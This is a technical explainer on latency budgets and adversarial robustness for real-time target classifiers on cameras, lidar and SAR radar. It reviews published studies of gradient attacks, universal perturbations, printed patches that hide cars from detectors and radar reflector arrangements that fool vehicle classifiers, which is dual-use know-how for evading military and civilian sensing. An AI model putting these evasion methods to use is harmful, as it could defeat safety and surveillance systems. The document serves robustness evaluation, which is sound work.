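# Adversarial robustness requirements for real-time automated target classification

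## What is automated target classification, and what does "real time" demand of it?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects of interest in sensor data and assigns each one a class, such as truck, ship, drone or pedestrian. In radar, a "target" is anything that sends back an echo, including civilian objects such as fishing boats. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists ship traffic management and fishery supervision as uses alongside vehicle and aircraft surveillance and national defence. Cars that brake automatically for cyclists do the same task, though there it is called "perception", and so do airport systems that distinguish small drones from gulls.

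Most current systems use a neural network, a function with many parameters that training fits to labelled examples. Such networks do well on inputs that resemble their training data, but a small, carefully chosen change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, can make them fail on an image that looks ordinary to a person. Many defences add computing time, and a classifier that triggers a brake or an alarm has very little time to spare.

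### From sensor to decision

Suppose a small drone flies towards an airfield, in view of a camera on a mast. In the sensing stage, the camera captures a frame and sends it to a computer. Detection searches the whole frame for regions that might hold an object and returns a box around a dark smudge forty pixels wide. Classification scores the contents of the box against each candidate class, say 0.8 for drone and 0.2 for bird. Tracking links the box to boxes from earlier frames to estimate the object's path and speed, and a run of good frames can outweigh a bad one. A person or a program then decides whether to hold the next departure.

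Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed much the same order for radar images in 1993. Zhou and colleagues describe a fast pre-screening stage that discarded clearly empty background, a discrimination stage that removed natural clutter, and a final stage that fully classified what remained. Many current networks find and label objects in a single pass, but treating the stages as separate still helps when tracing a failure. If the detector misses the drone, the classifier never receives it, and if the classifier outputs "bird" thirty times a second, the tracker will adopt that label.

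The sensor determines what an attacker can interfere with and how often new data arrive. A visible-light camera records colour and fine detail but is of little use in darkness or thick fog. A thermal infrared camera records heat, so a warm engine stands out at night, but its images usually have less detail. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), carried on a moving aircraft or satellite, combines many radar echoes into an image. It works in nearly all weather and light, but its images are grainy with speckle and look little like photographs. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points, each with a measured distance. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of vehicle perception, gives typical rates of 30 to 60 frames a second for cameras, 10 to 20 for lidar and 10 to 30 for radar. A system that combines sensors also needs time to align data of different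 ages.

### Deadlines, averages and worst cases

"Real time" means that an answer has a deadline, not that it is fast. Missing a hard deadline even once counts as a system failure, as in an engine controller. After a soft deadline, an answer loses value gradually, as a late video frame does. Perception for driving falls between the two, because one late frame is often harmless but several in a row may not be.

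The acceptable latency depends on speed, sensor rate, braking distance and control policy, and the standard levels of driving automation define no universal figure, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Researchers can find the limit for a particular system by experiment. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests that added artificial delay to driving networks. With up to 100 milliseconds (ms) of delay, the networks completed about 92 to 100% of their routes. Performance dropped sharply around 150 ms, and at 200 ms the networks completed at most about 8% of their routes, with collision rates of 83 to 100%. The 150 ms figure is specific to those models and routes, but the sharp drop is a more general warning that a few extra milliseconds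 for a defence may barely affect performance at one operating point and greatly reduce it at another.

Whether a system meets its deadline depends on which latency figure one uses. A system can have a low average latency and still occasionally be very slow. The 99th-percentile latency is the time that 99 runs in 100 do not exceed, so at 30 frames a second, a system that meets its deadline by this measure can still miss it about every 3.3 seconds. The industry benchmark that Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) describe in *MLPerf Automotive* uses the 99.9th percentile for its driving tasks, which still allows a slow frame about every 33 seconds. They chose it partly for convenience, since a stricter percentile needs more samples and they wanted a benchmark run to take about a day rather than weeks.

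Whether a system meets its deadline can depend on the percentile chosen. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system with ten lidar sweeps a second and a deadline of 100 ms. The system delivered 99.88% of its messages on time, so it meets the deadline at the 99th percentile but not at the 99.9th. Roughly one message is late every 83 seconds.

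Even a high percentile of measured run times can fall short of the worst-case execution time, which is the longest a computation can take on given hardware over all permitted inputs. A test that misses the slowest case will underestimate it. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, treats an upper bound on this time as a necessary step in building a hard real-time system, and explains that caches, pipelines and branch prediction make the bound hard to find. Those features speed up the typical run by predicting what the program will need next, but a wrong prediction adds time.

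Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most networks, also make timing hard to predict. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) ran a standard image classifier 100,000 times on one fixed input, so that any variation in timing could not come from the image. On a Jetson Orin, a small computer common in robots, the slowest frame in the worst series took 4.4 times the median. On one data-centre GPU, it took 23.6 times the median. The paper's remedy is an FPGA, a chip that a designer can wire for one computation so that the number of clock cycles stays fixed. On that chip, the slowest frame stayed within 1.5 times the median. Even there, the part with an analytical bound accounts for only 11.6 ms of the roughly 1.3 seconds the full pipeline needs per frame, and the timing of the rest is known only from measurement. "Worst-case latency" in a specification may therefore mean either a proven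 bound or the slowest run observed, and it is worth checking which.

Some of the jitter (variation in latency) arises outside the network. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) measured 4.83 ms of jitter in a 60-frames-a-second camera-to-display pipeline when the CPU directed each frame, and 0.66 ms when it did not. They work at NVIDIA and were testing their own framework, so the size of the improvement deserves some caution. Even so, the baseline jitter is worrying, because it is more than a quarter of the 16.7 ms that each frame lasts.

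### Why frames per second mislead

Product pages often give throughput, the number of images a system handles per second, but a system can have high throughput while every answer is old. Suppose four stages of 30 ms each work like an assembly line on four successive frames. An answer comes out every 30 ms, and each one describes the world as it was 120 ms ago. Batching, where a GPU processes several images together for efficiency, also adds delay. With batches of eight from a 30-frames-a-second camera, the first frame waits about 233 ms for the eighth to arrive before any computing starts. *DARIS* (2025) notes that real-time schedulers typically cannot batch for this reason. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of SAR classifiers, times one image at a time because radar ATR operates that way.

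For a brake or an alarm, the important measure is how old the result is when it arrives. *PRISA* (2026), a lidar system that assesses collision risk at road junctions, takes 21 ms for perception, 143 ms to predict where road users will go and 30 ms to assess the risk when it runs entirely on its own hardware. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres in those 194 ms. Timing only the perception stage would make the system appear about nine times as fast. The roadside lidar paper could not compare its total runtime with earlier work because most of that work reports only inference or detection time.

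A benchmark can also understate a system's latency by keeping it constantly busy. Shojaei and colleagues offer two test modes, one that sends each query as soon as the last has finished and one that sends queries at a fixed rate, with idle gaps, as a camera would. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, in tests of traffic-sign recognition on a Jetson Orin Nano, detection and tracking took 30.2 ms per run when runs came in quick succession and 53.9 ms when they were infrequent, probably because the GPU lowered its clock speed while idle.

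### A budget of 33 milliseconds

A camera at 30 frames a second delivers a frame every 33.3 ms. If the system is to finish each frame before the next one arrives, it has 33.3 ms from the end of the exposure. The division of that time below is invented, though the magnitudes are plausible for a small network on decent hardware.

| Stage | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Reading out and transferring the frame | 4 |
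| Resizing and scaling the pixels | 2 |
| Detection | 9 |
| Classification of one object | 4 |
| Tracking | 2 |
| Decision and output | 4 |
| Total | 25 |

Slack is the time between the normal end of processing and the deadline. With deadline $D$ and total time $T$, it is $S = D - T$, here 33.3 − 25 = 8.3 ms. When $S$ is negative, the frame is late, and Gu and colleagues call the overrun its tardiness.

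If the classifier handles objects one after another, a second and a third object use up 8 of the 8.3 ms, and a fourth makes the frame 3.7 ms late. The traffic-sign system in *Beyond Benchmarks* slows down in the same way, by about 20 ms for each additional region. Because execution time depends so heavily on the number of objects and the complexity of the scene, *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that engineers can rarely act on a single worst-case or average figure. The number of objects does not always predict latency, either. Que and colleagues timed one model whose workload depends on the scene and found large swings in latency that had practically no correlation with the number of objects in view.

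Defences use the same slack. The time they add is naturally measured in forward passes. A forward pass is one run of an input through the network, and it takes 4 ms for the classifier in the table. Two extra passes would just fit. A defence that classified ten altered copies of the image and took a vote would add nine passes, or 36 ms, making the answer almost 28 ms late unless the hardware could run the copies in parallel. Processing time also varies a good deal with the hardware. One of the networks that Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested needed 2.8 ms per image on a workstation GPU and 17.4 ms on a small FPGA board comparable to what a satellite might carry. If the classifier in the table took 17.4 ms, there would be no slack even without a defence.

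### What the attacker may do, and how to score the result

A statement that a classifier is "robust" means nothing until someone says against what. The threat model is that statement: what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A common one in research gives the attacker full knowledge of the network, lets them alter every pixel slightly, and counts any wrong class as a success. "Slightly" needs a number, the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. For an original image $x$ and an altered image $x'$, the usual rule is

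$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

so no pixel $i$ may move by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a pixel of brightness 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. This suits an attacker who edits the digital image. It describes a sticker on a real vehicle badly, since a sticker changes a few pixels by a great deal and leaves the others alone.

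If a classifier correctly labels 95 of 100 unmodified test images, its clean accuracy is 95%. If an attack within the budget then causes errors on 25 of those 95, the classifier's robust accuracy under that attack is 70%. For 50 of the remaining 70, a mathematical proof guarantees that no change within the budget can alter the predicted class, so the certified accuracy is 50%. The attack failed on the other 20, but a better one might succeed. Accuracy against the best possible attacker is therefore between 50% and 70%. Stronger attacks can narrow this range from above, and better proofs from below.

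Measured gaps can be that large. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested a network trained specifically to resist attacks that follow its own gradients. They used such an attack, with a budget of 8/255, on MSTAR, a standard set of SAR images of ground vehicles. Clean accuracy was 97.57% and robust accuracy was 75.71%, a difference of about 530 errors on 2,425 test images. On a set of ship images, the same design fell from 54.52% to 42.36%. This drop is smaller, about 12 points against 22, but the ship classifier is far less accurate. It would still score better under a requirement that limited only the drop, so the requirement must also set a minimum robust accuracy. Both robust accuracy figures were measured against one attack and do not guarantee the same performance against another.

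None of the three accuracies accounts for time. Gu and colleagues separate attacks on integrity, which make the answer wrong, from attacks on availability, such as latency attacks, which make it slow. A latency attack may leave the class correct, so a test that checks only labels can miss it. For safety-related uses, *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) requires a prediction to be correct and to arrive within the time limit. If 10 of the 70 answers that stayed correct under attack, out of 100 images, arrived after the 33 ms limit, and the system had no use for late answers, the figure to report would be 60%.

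## How does a small change to the input alter the class?

A classifier turns thousands of pixel values into a few scores, one for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels can change the output from truck to bulldozer, mainly because many small effects add up. Each pixel has little effect on the scores by itself, but the attacker chooses whether to brighten or darken each one so that thousands of these effects raise the bulldozer score relative to the truck score.

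### Many small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier that separates two classes with one score:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_i$ sets how strongly the pixel counts towards "truck" or, if the weight is negative, towards "bulldozer". If the total is positive, the class is "truck".

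An attacker who may move each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ does best by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one, each by the full $\varepsilon$. Nothing cancels, and the score falls by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the mean absolute weight. A 128 by 128 image has 16,384 pixels. With $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.0314$, each pixel contributes only about 0.0003, but the total shift is about 5.1. Under the usual logistic conversion of scores to probabilities, an image with a score of 2.5 is a truck with probability 92%. After the shift, its score is about −2.6 and the probability is 7%.

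Random noise of the same size barely changes the classifier's score, because about half the pixel changes raise it and the rest lower it. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical shift from random signs is $\varepsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.04, which is 128 times smaller than the shift an attacker can produce. A classifier can therefore pass a sensor-noise test comfortably and still fail against an attacker.

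Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, when many researchers blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Their clearest demonstration used a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% under attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. That is a large perturbation, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them. They also tested whether adding random noise to the training digits would protect a neural network. The network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits when trained without noise, and 86.2% and 90.4% when trained with two different kinds of noise.

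If the mean weight stays the same, the formula also implies that larger images are easier to attack, since doubling the width and height quadruples $n$. Training does not guarantee that the mean weight stays the same, so a camera with twice the resolution in each dimension is not necessarily four times as vulnerable.

### Where the linear account falls short

A deep network passes the image through many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so the effect of brightening one pixel depends on all the others. Very close to a given image, however, the network behaves almost linearly, and its gradient (how much the output changes per unit change in each pixel) takes the place of a linear model's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this near-linearity is partly by design, since engineers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train.

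The linear approximation gets worse with distance from the image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and a match between perturbation and gradient that weakened as the perturbation budget grew. Neither should happen if the linear account were complete.

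The account also does not show that a deep network has to be vulnerable. A linear classifier cannot keep its score constant around each training image while giving different images different scores, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network can represent a function that does both. Ordinary training does not favor such a function, because it measures error only on the training images and not on the images close to them.

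### The single-step and projected gradient attacks

Both standard test attacks use the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when a network with parameters $\theta$ assigns a low probability to the correct class $y$ of image $x$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise the loss.

The single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which they call the fast gradient sign method, is

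$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the sign of each value, +1 or −1, and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ changes every pixel by the maximum allowed. This is the best attack on the linear truck classifier. For a deep network, it assumes that the slope at $x$ stays the same across the whole change, which may not be true.

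Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the slope after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^{(t)}$, and $\alpha$ is the step size, usually much smaller than $\varepsilon$. If a pixel differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it back to the limit. Testers often run the attack from several random starting points within the budget and keep the worst result.

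PGD became the standard test largely because of experiments by Mądry and colleagues. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiments used small images, and the researchers allow that gradient methods may miss isolated perturbations with much higher loss. Accuracy under PGD is therefore only an upper estimate of accuracy against the best attacker.

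Both methods need the network's parameters and the particular image, and both take time. If a forward pass takes 4 ms, as in the earlier 33 ms budget, and the backward pass that computes the gradient takes just as long, then 50 steps of PGD take 400 ms. Twelve more camera frames arrive in that time, so an attacker on similar hardware could not compute a new PGD perturbation for each frame before the classifier processes it.

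### Attacks prepared in advance

An attacker can avoid both obstacles by preparing the perturbation beforehand on a surrogate, a substitute network trained on similar data. This works because perturbations often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another that the attacker has never examined. On the linear account, transfer occurs because the gradients of two networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to agree in sign on many pixels, so the same changes push both scores the wrong way.

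Attacks usually succeed less often when they are transferred from another model. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD classified 46% of small colour photographs correctly when the attacker had full access, and 64% under transferred attacks. On handwritten digits the figures were 89% and 95%. Testing the photograph classifier only with transferred attacks would have overstated its accuracy against an attacker with full access by 18 percentage points.

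An attack made without access to a network can sometimes cause more errors than a direct attack on it. Goodfellow and colleagues hardened a network by training it on single-step attacks. A new single-step attack on the hardened network caused an error rate of 17.9%, while images altered to fool an ordinary network caused 19.6% when transferred to the hardened one. The direct attack had therefore not found the worst case. This makes transferred attacks a useful check even when the threat model includes full access to the network.

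A universal perturbation goes a step further, because one fixed pattern works on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a pattern $v$, within a size limit $\xi$, for which

$$\Pr_x\big(k(x+v) \neq k(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $k(x)$ is the class that the network assigns to image $x$, and $\delta$ is the share of images on which the attacker will accept failure. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a way to search for such a pattern by running PGD on the loss averaged over many images instead of the loss on one.

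Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns from 10,000 photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. A single pattern that shifted each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels changed the predicted class of 77.8% to 93.7% of the unseen images, depending on the network. Patterns made for one network and applied to another changed 39% to 74% of predictions. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, changed over 30% of labels on one network.

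Those networks are about a decade old, and a label is easier to change among a thousand everyday categories, many of them similar, than among ten vehicle types. The figures also count any change of label, including on images the network had already misclassified. The timing still matters for any system with a deadline, because the attacker does all the computing beforehand and only adds a stored array to the frame at the moment of use. A short deadline therefore gives no protection against this attack, although it limits the time for a defence to run.

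Filtering out one known pattern would not help much. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues generated five patterns for the same network by shuffling the training images, and the patterns were almost unrelated (their normalised inner products did not exceed 0.1). In all of these experiments, the attacker can alter the digital image, so they don't show whether an object in front of the sensor can have the same effect.

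### The MSTAR radar images and their limits

Most of the radar evidence comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of SAR images that two American defence research bodies, AFRL and DARPA, released in the late 1990s. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) calls it a key academic benchmark for three decades. The public version shows ten types of military vehicle, including tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, at a resolution of one foot. In the standard test, researchers train networks on images taken at a depression angle (the radar beam's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and evaluate them on new images taken at 15°.

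The standard test has become so easy that it no longer separates good classifiers. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the best reported accuracy from 84.66% in 2014 to 99.13% in 2016, and later designs have competed for the remaining fraction of a percentage point. The test also skips detection, because each image is a small crop with one vehicle in the middle.

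A two-degree change of angle is also mild. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder tests at 30° and 45°. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested larger gaps between training and test angles on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89% at that angle and 57.9% on average at an angle 15° away, with no attacker involved.

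Some MSTAR studies make the test even easier by splitting the images randomly into training and test sets. The radar imaged each vehicle from all sides in small steps of angle, so neighbouring views are near-duplicates, and Shaya warns that a random split puts them in both sets.

### What small perturbations do to radar classifiers

Chen and colleagues trained five networks on MSTAR in the standard way, with 2,747 training and 2,425 test images, and attacked them with six methods that use full knowledge of the network. Their main limit on the change to each pixel was $\varepsilon = 1/255$, a single brightness level and the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can record. PGD ran for 50 steps. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks that were not specially trained to resist attacks.

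| Network | Clean | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 98.93 | 34.35 | 26.31 |
| VGG11 | 98.27 | 9.24 | 7.26 |
| VGG16 | 99.01 | 13.17 | 8.62 |
| ResNet18 | 99.05 | 18.02 | 6.76 |
| ResNet101 | 97.07 | 50.76 | 27.67 |

ResNet18's errors rise from about 23 to about 2,260. In the linear example, one brightness level would shift the score by only 0.64, so these networks must have much steeper gradients than the invented weights, much narrower margins between classes, or both. The two attack columns also show that relying on the linear approximation can overstate robustness. ResNet101 has 51% robust accuracy if a requirement specifies only the single-step attack, but 50 smaller steps within the same budget reduce it to 28%.

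Accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. The five networks are within two points of each other on clean images but up to 21 points apart under PGD. Size is also a poor predictor, since the two best networks under PGD are the smallest, A-ConvNet with 0.39 million parameters, and the largest, ResNet101 with 42.5 million.

The ranking does not carry over to other radar images. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on satellite radar images of three kinds of ship, where accuracy on unaltered images was about 80%. A-ConvNet was again among the best, with 52.86% accuracy under PGD, but ResNet101 fell to 11.24%, the lowest of the five. Tankers make up 41% of that test set, so always answering "tanker" would have been more accurate than four of the five networks were under attack.

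A second MSTAR study supports the same conclusion, though its numbers need careful interpretation. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight networks, including recent transformer designs. On average, the single-step method turned 69.75% of correctly classified images into errors, and PGD turned 72.95%. The paper's image-quality figures imply that the attacks typically changed each pixel by roughly seven brightness levels, far more than in the Chen study, yet they succeeded less often than on three of Chen's five networks.

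Differences in training and image handling may explain part of this. The attack may also have been poorly tuned. On three of the eight networks, PGD did worse than the single-step attack, although a well-tuned attack with many steps should do at least as well. Those networks are therefore probably more vulnerable than the published averages suggest. The study also split MSTAR at random, which makes its clean accuracies of 96 to 99.65% hard to compare with results from the standard test.

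These budgets limit changes to pixels, but radar records echoes. Wickramasinghe and colleagues chose 8/255 because robustness research commonly uses it as a change strong enough to test a model but hard for a person to see. Visibility to a person is a strange criterion for radar, where an attacker is limited by how they can alter the echo.

In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018), Goodwin, Brown and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory perturbed the simulated radar signal before image formation when training their networks, but measured robustness on the finished images. A basic network sorted simulated cones, cylinders and two other shapes with 89.6% accuracy. The smallest change they could find that altered its chosen class averaged about 2% of the image's overall magnitude.

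The results cited here do not settle whether radar classifiers are more fragile than camera classifiers. Wickramasinghe and colleagues say they are, because SAR images are noisy and low in contrast. Zhang and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that radar images contain so little information that an effective attack often has to be more visible than on a photograph. Neither group ran the same networks, budget and attack on both kinds of image. In older work on camera images, Goodfellow and colleagues caused an error rate of 87% on small colour photographs with the single-step method, but they applied their budget of 0.1 to rescaled pixel values, so it cannot be compared directly with the single brightness level that Chen and colleagues used on radar. The linear argument applies to thermal infrared images too, since they are also arrays of numbers, but it gives no way to rank the sensors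 by fragility, which requires measuring the trained classifiers.

### How much of the score comes from the background?

A radar classifier can identify a vehicle correctly from the ground around it. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a 16-pixel frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 99.1% with full images. Researchers have known of the problem since 2004, and it also appears in the newer ATRNet-STAR dataset. Although that dataset covers several kinds of terrain, the background alone gave 63.3% accuracy, against 2.5% for guessing. A control that revealed only the position of the blanked square scored 5.2%, so the placement of the vehicles explains little of this accuracy.

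The experiment shows that the background contains enough information to identify the class. It does not show that a network given the full image uses that information, because Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input. A 2021 experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, gives more direct evidence. They tested a network trained on full images after removing the background from the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, nearly as low as when they hid the vehicle (27%). Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar blank areas.

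Shaya's test with a change of scene avoids part of this difficulty. Networks were trained on ATRNet-STAR images from two simple scenes and tested on images from three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8% with full images and 30.8% when only the vehicle was visible in both training and testing. This improvement is hard to explain unless the full-image network had learned to use the ground, which then led it to wrong answers in the new scenes. Pretraining did not solve this problem. SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8% on full images and 26.1% with the vehicle alone.

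Reliance on the background also gives an attacker more pixels to exploit. The typical vehicle box in ATRNet-STAR measures 45 by 45 pixels, about 12% of the image. If the weights in the linear example had the same average size everywhere, pixels outside the box would contribute 4.5 of the 5.1 points of shift. Giving those pixels no weight would limit the shift to 0.6 points, although the classifier might compensate with larger weights on the vehicle.

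This is suggestive, but little direct evidence links background reliance to adversarial weakness. Zhang and colleagues assert a link and support it with heatmaps of the image regions a network relies on. Chen and colleagues show examples in which an ordinary network relies on the background and one trained against PGD relies more on the target. Heatmaps of chosen images can illustrate a pattern but cannot show how common it is, and neither group measured how much robust accuracy rises when the background is removed.

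The 75.71% robust accuracy that Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured on MSTAR at 8/255 came from test images that share their background with the training images. Part of such a score could come from robustly recognising the background, and the network would lose that part on different ground even without an attack. Shaya recommends reporting background-only and vehicle-only accuracy beside every headline figure, which takes two extra training runs. Robustness claims should also be tested with the same attack on images from a scene that is not in the training data.

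## Do these attacks work on real objects and real sensors?

These attacks sometimes work on real objects and sensors, but the evidence is much more limited than it is for stored images. In one test, printed patterns on real cars lowered a camera-based detector's confidence from tens of metres away, but the attacker had a complete copy of the detector. Researchers have so far tested physical attacks on radar only in simulation. People who have studied the military risk disagree about how much either result matters.

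### Changing an object instead of an image

An attacker who can reach the stored image, or the data stream between camera and computer, can set the pixel values directly. An attacker who paints a vehicle has less control, because the pixels that reach the classifier also depend on viewing angle, distance, sunlight, haze, motion blur and sensor noise, few of which the attacker controls.

For an object $o$ of true class $y$ with a physical change $p$, let $R(o,p,t)$ be the image that the sensor records under viewing conditions $t$. The attack's success rate is

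$$q(p) = \Pr_{t \sim T}\big(k(R(o,p,t)) \neq y\big).$$

As before, $k$ gives the class that the network assigns to an image. $T$ is the mix of viewing conditions in the test. A pattern made for one camera position may succeed nearly every time if $T$ contains only that position, but almost never if $T$ covers every direction from which an aircraft could approach. A published success rate for a physical attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $T$.

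A camera captures less detail of an object as distance increases. An object of width $w$ at distance $d$ appears about $fw/d$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $f = 2{,}000$, a car roof 1.6 metres wide spans 32 pixels at 100 metres and 8 pixels at 400 metres. A painted detail 5 centimetres across fills one pixel at 100 metres. At 400 metres, sixteen such details blend into a single pixel, and much of the pattern disappears.

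Digital attacks avoid this problem because the attacker adds the pattern after the camera has formed the image. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), researchers added a single pattern, which changed each pixel by at most 8/255, to stored video of military and civilian vehicles. They computed the pattern from vehicles filmed at 1,500 metres and applied it to video from other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell by a median of more than 95%. This score, which runs from 0 to 100%, drops when a detector misses objects, misplaces its boxes or reports objects that are not there. A pattern computed from two vehicle types worked equally well on the other seven.

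The digital pattern stays the same size in pixels at any distance from the vehicle, so this result doesn't show that a painted pattern would work at those distances. The attacker would also need the detector's parameters and access to the camera or its output. Van Lier and colleagues call full knowledge of the detector a worst case, and consider such an attack unlikely against a well-protected military system but severe if it happened.

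### Printed patterns in front of a camera

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested whether adversarial patterns that work on stored images also work on real objects. They computed the patterns with full knowledge of the vehicle detector, printed them, and placed them either on cars or on the ground around the cars. They filmed three cars from about 40 metres up beside a street, and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. The 7,351 frames from the two sites include cars in sun and shade, and both parked and moving cars on the street.

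Their physical measure is the detector's average confidence that an object is present, divided by its average confidence for the same car without a pattern. On the street, patterns on the cars reduced this ratio to between 0.20 and 0.34, while patterns on the ground reduced it to 0.43 for one car and 0.75 for another. In the car park, the ratios for patterns on cars were 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75.

These ratios compare average confidence scores, so they don't show how often the system detects a car. If a car normally scores 0.95 and the ratio is 0.34, its average score is about 0.32, and whether the system still reports the car depends on the threshold its designers chose. An average can also combine frames with very low scores and frames with high ones. The detector, YOLOv3, dates from 2018, and a current one might do better or worse.

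Woo and Lee found that patterns on the ground reduced confidence most in edited images, while patterns on the cars reduced it most outdoors. They conclude that the best digital attack is not the best physical one. By mAP, however, patterns on the cars were already slightly more damaging in the edited images, so this conclusion depends on the choice of measure.

Those edited images also included a valuable control, a random pattern of the same size in the same place.

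| Edited street images | mAP (%) |
|---|---|
| No pattern | 56.22 |
| Random pattern on the car | 20.01 |
| Optimised pattern on the car | 5.98 |
| Random pattern around the car | 27.28 |
| Optimised pattern around the car | 7.46 |

The random pattern on the car accounts for about 36 of the 50 points lost, so most of the loss came from covering part of a familiar object with something unfamiliar, and optimisation added the rest. Optimisation mattered more for confidence scores, which fell by 29% with the random pattern and 73% with the optimised one. The outdoor results compare cars with optimised patterns only to bare cars, so they don't show how much effect a random pattern would have had.

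### Why radar is different

Paint changes how a surface reflects visible light. A SAR image depends instead on how strongly, and with what timing, each part of the scene sends a radar pulse back to the antenna. The echoes add as waves. If the scene contributes an echo of strength $a$ to a pixel and an added reflector contributes one of strength $b$, the brightness (as an amplitude) is

$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\Delta},$$

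where $\Delta$ is the phase difference between the two echoes. If both have strength 1, the result can be anywhere from 0 to 2. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres, moving the reflector 7.5 millimetres towards the radar changes the round trip by half a wavelength, which can turn the largest value into the smallest. When the added echo is much stronger than the scene's, phase matters little, but the reflector then appears as a bright point. Image formation also spreads each echo over neighbouring pixels, so an attacker on the ground cannot choose pixel values one by one, as the digital attacks on MSTAR assumed.

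A reflector's brightness also varies with the direction of the radar. According to *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), earlier simulations assumed that the attacker knew this direction and could point every reflector at the radar. *SAIPAS* removed that assumption. Its program simulated the echo from a set of reflectors and the radar image formed from it, and searched for one arrangement that would mislead a vehicle classifier across a range of viewing angles.

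The arrangements the researchers found fooled the small A-ConvNet network in 69.1% of views on average when the attacker knew the network fully but not the viewing angle. Random arrangements that covered the same directions fooled it in 7.4% of views, so bright clutter alone explains little of the effect in this experiment. The rate reached 99.2% when the attacker knew the angle exactly and the researchers tested only the image used for the search. They point out that earlier studies used this single-angle setting. A near-perfect rate from such a study may not predict how often the attack would fool a radar that passes on an unexpected course.

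The attacks partly carried over to networks that the attacker had not examined. Arrangements computed against A-ConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, in 76.9% of views, but most attacks computed from other networks were less effective when transferred.

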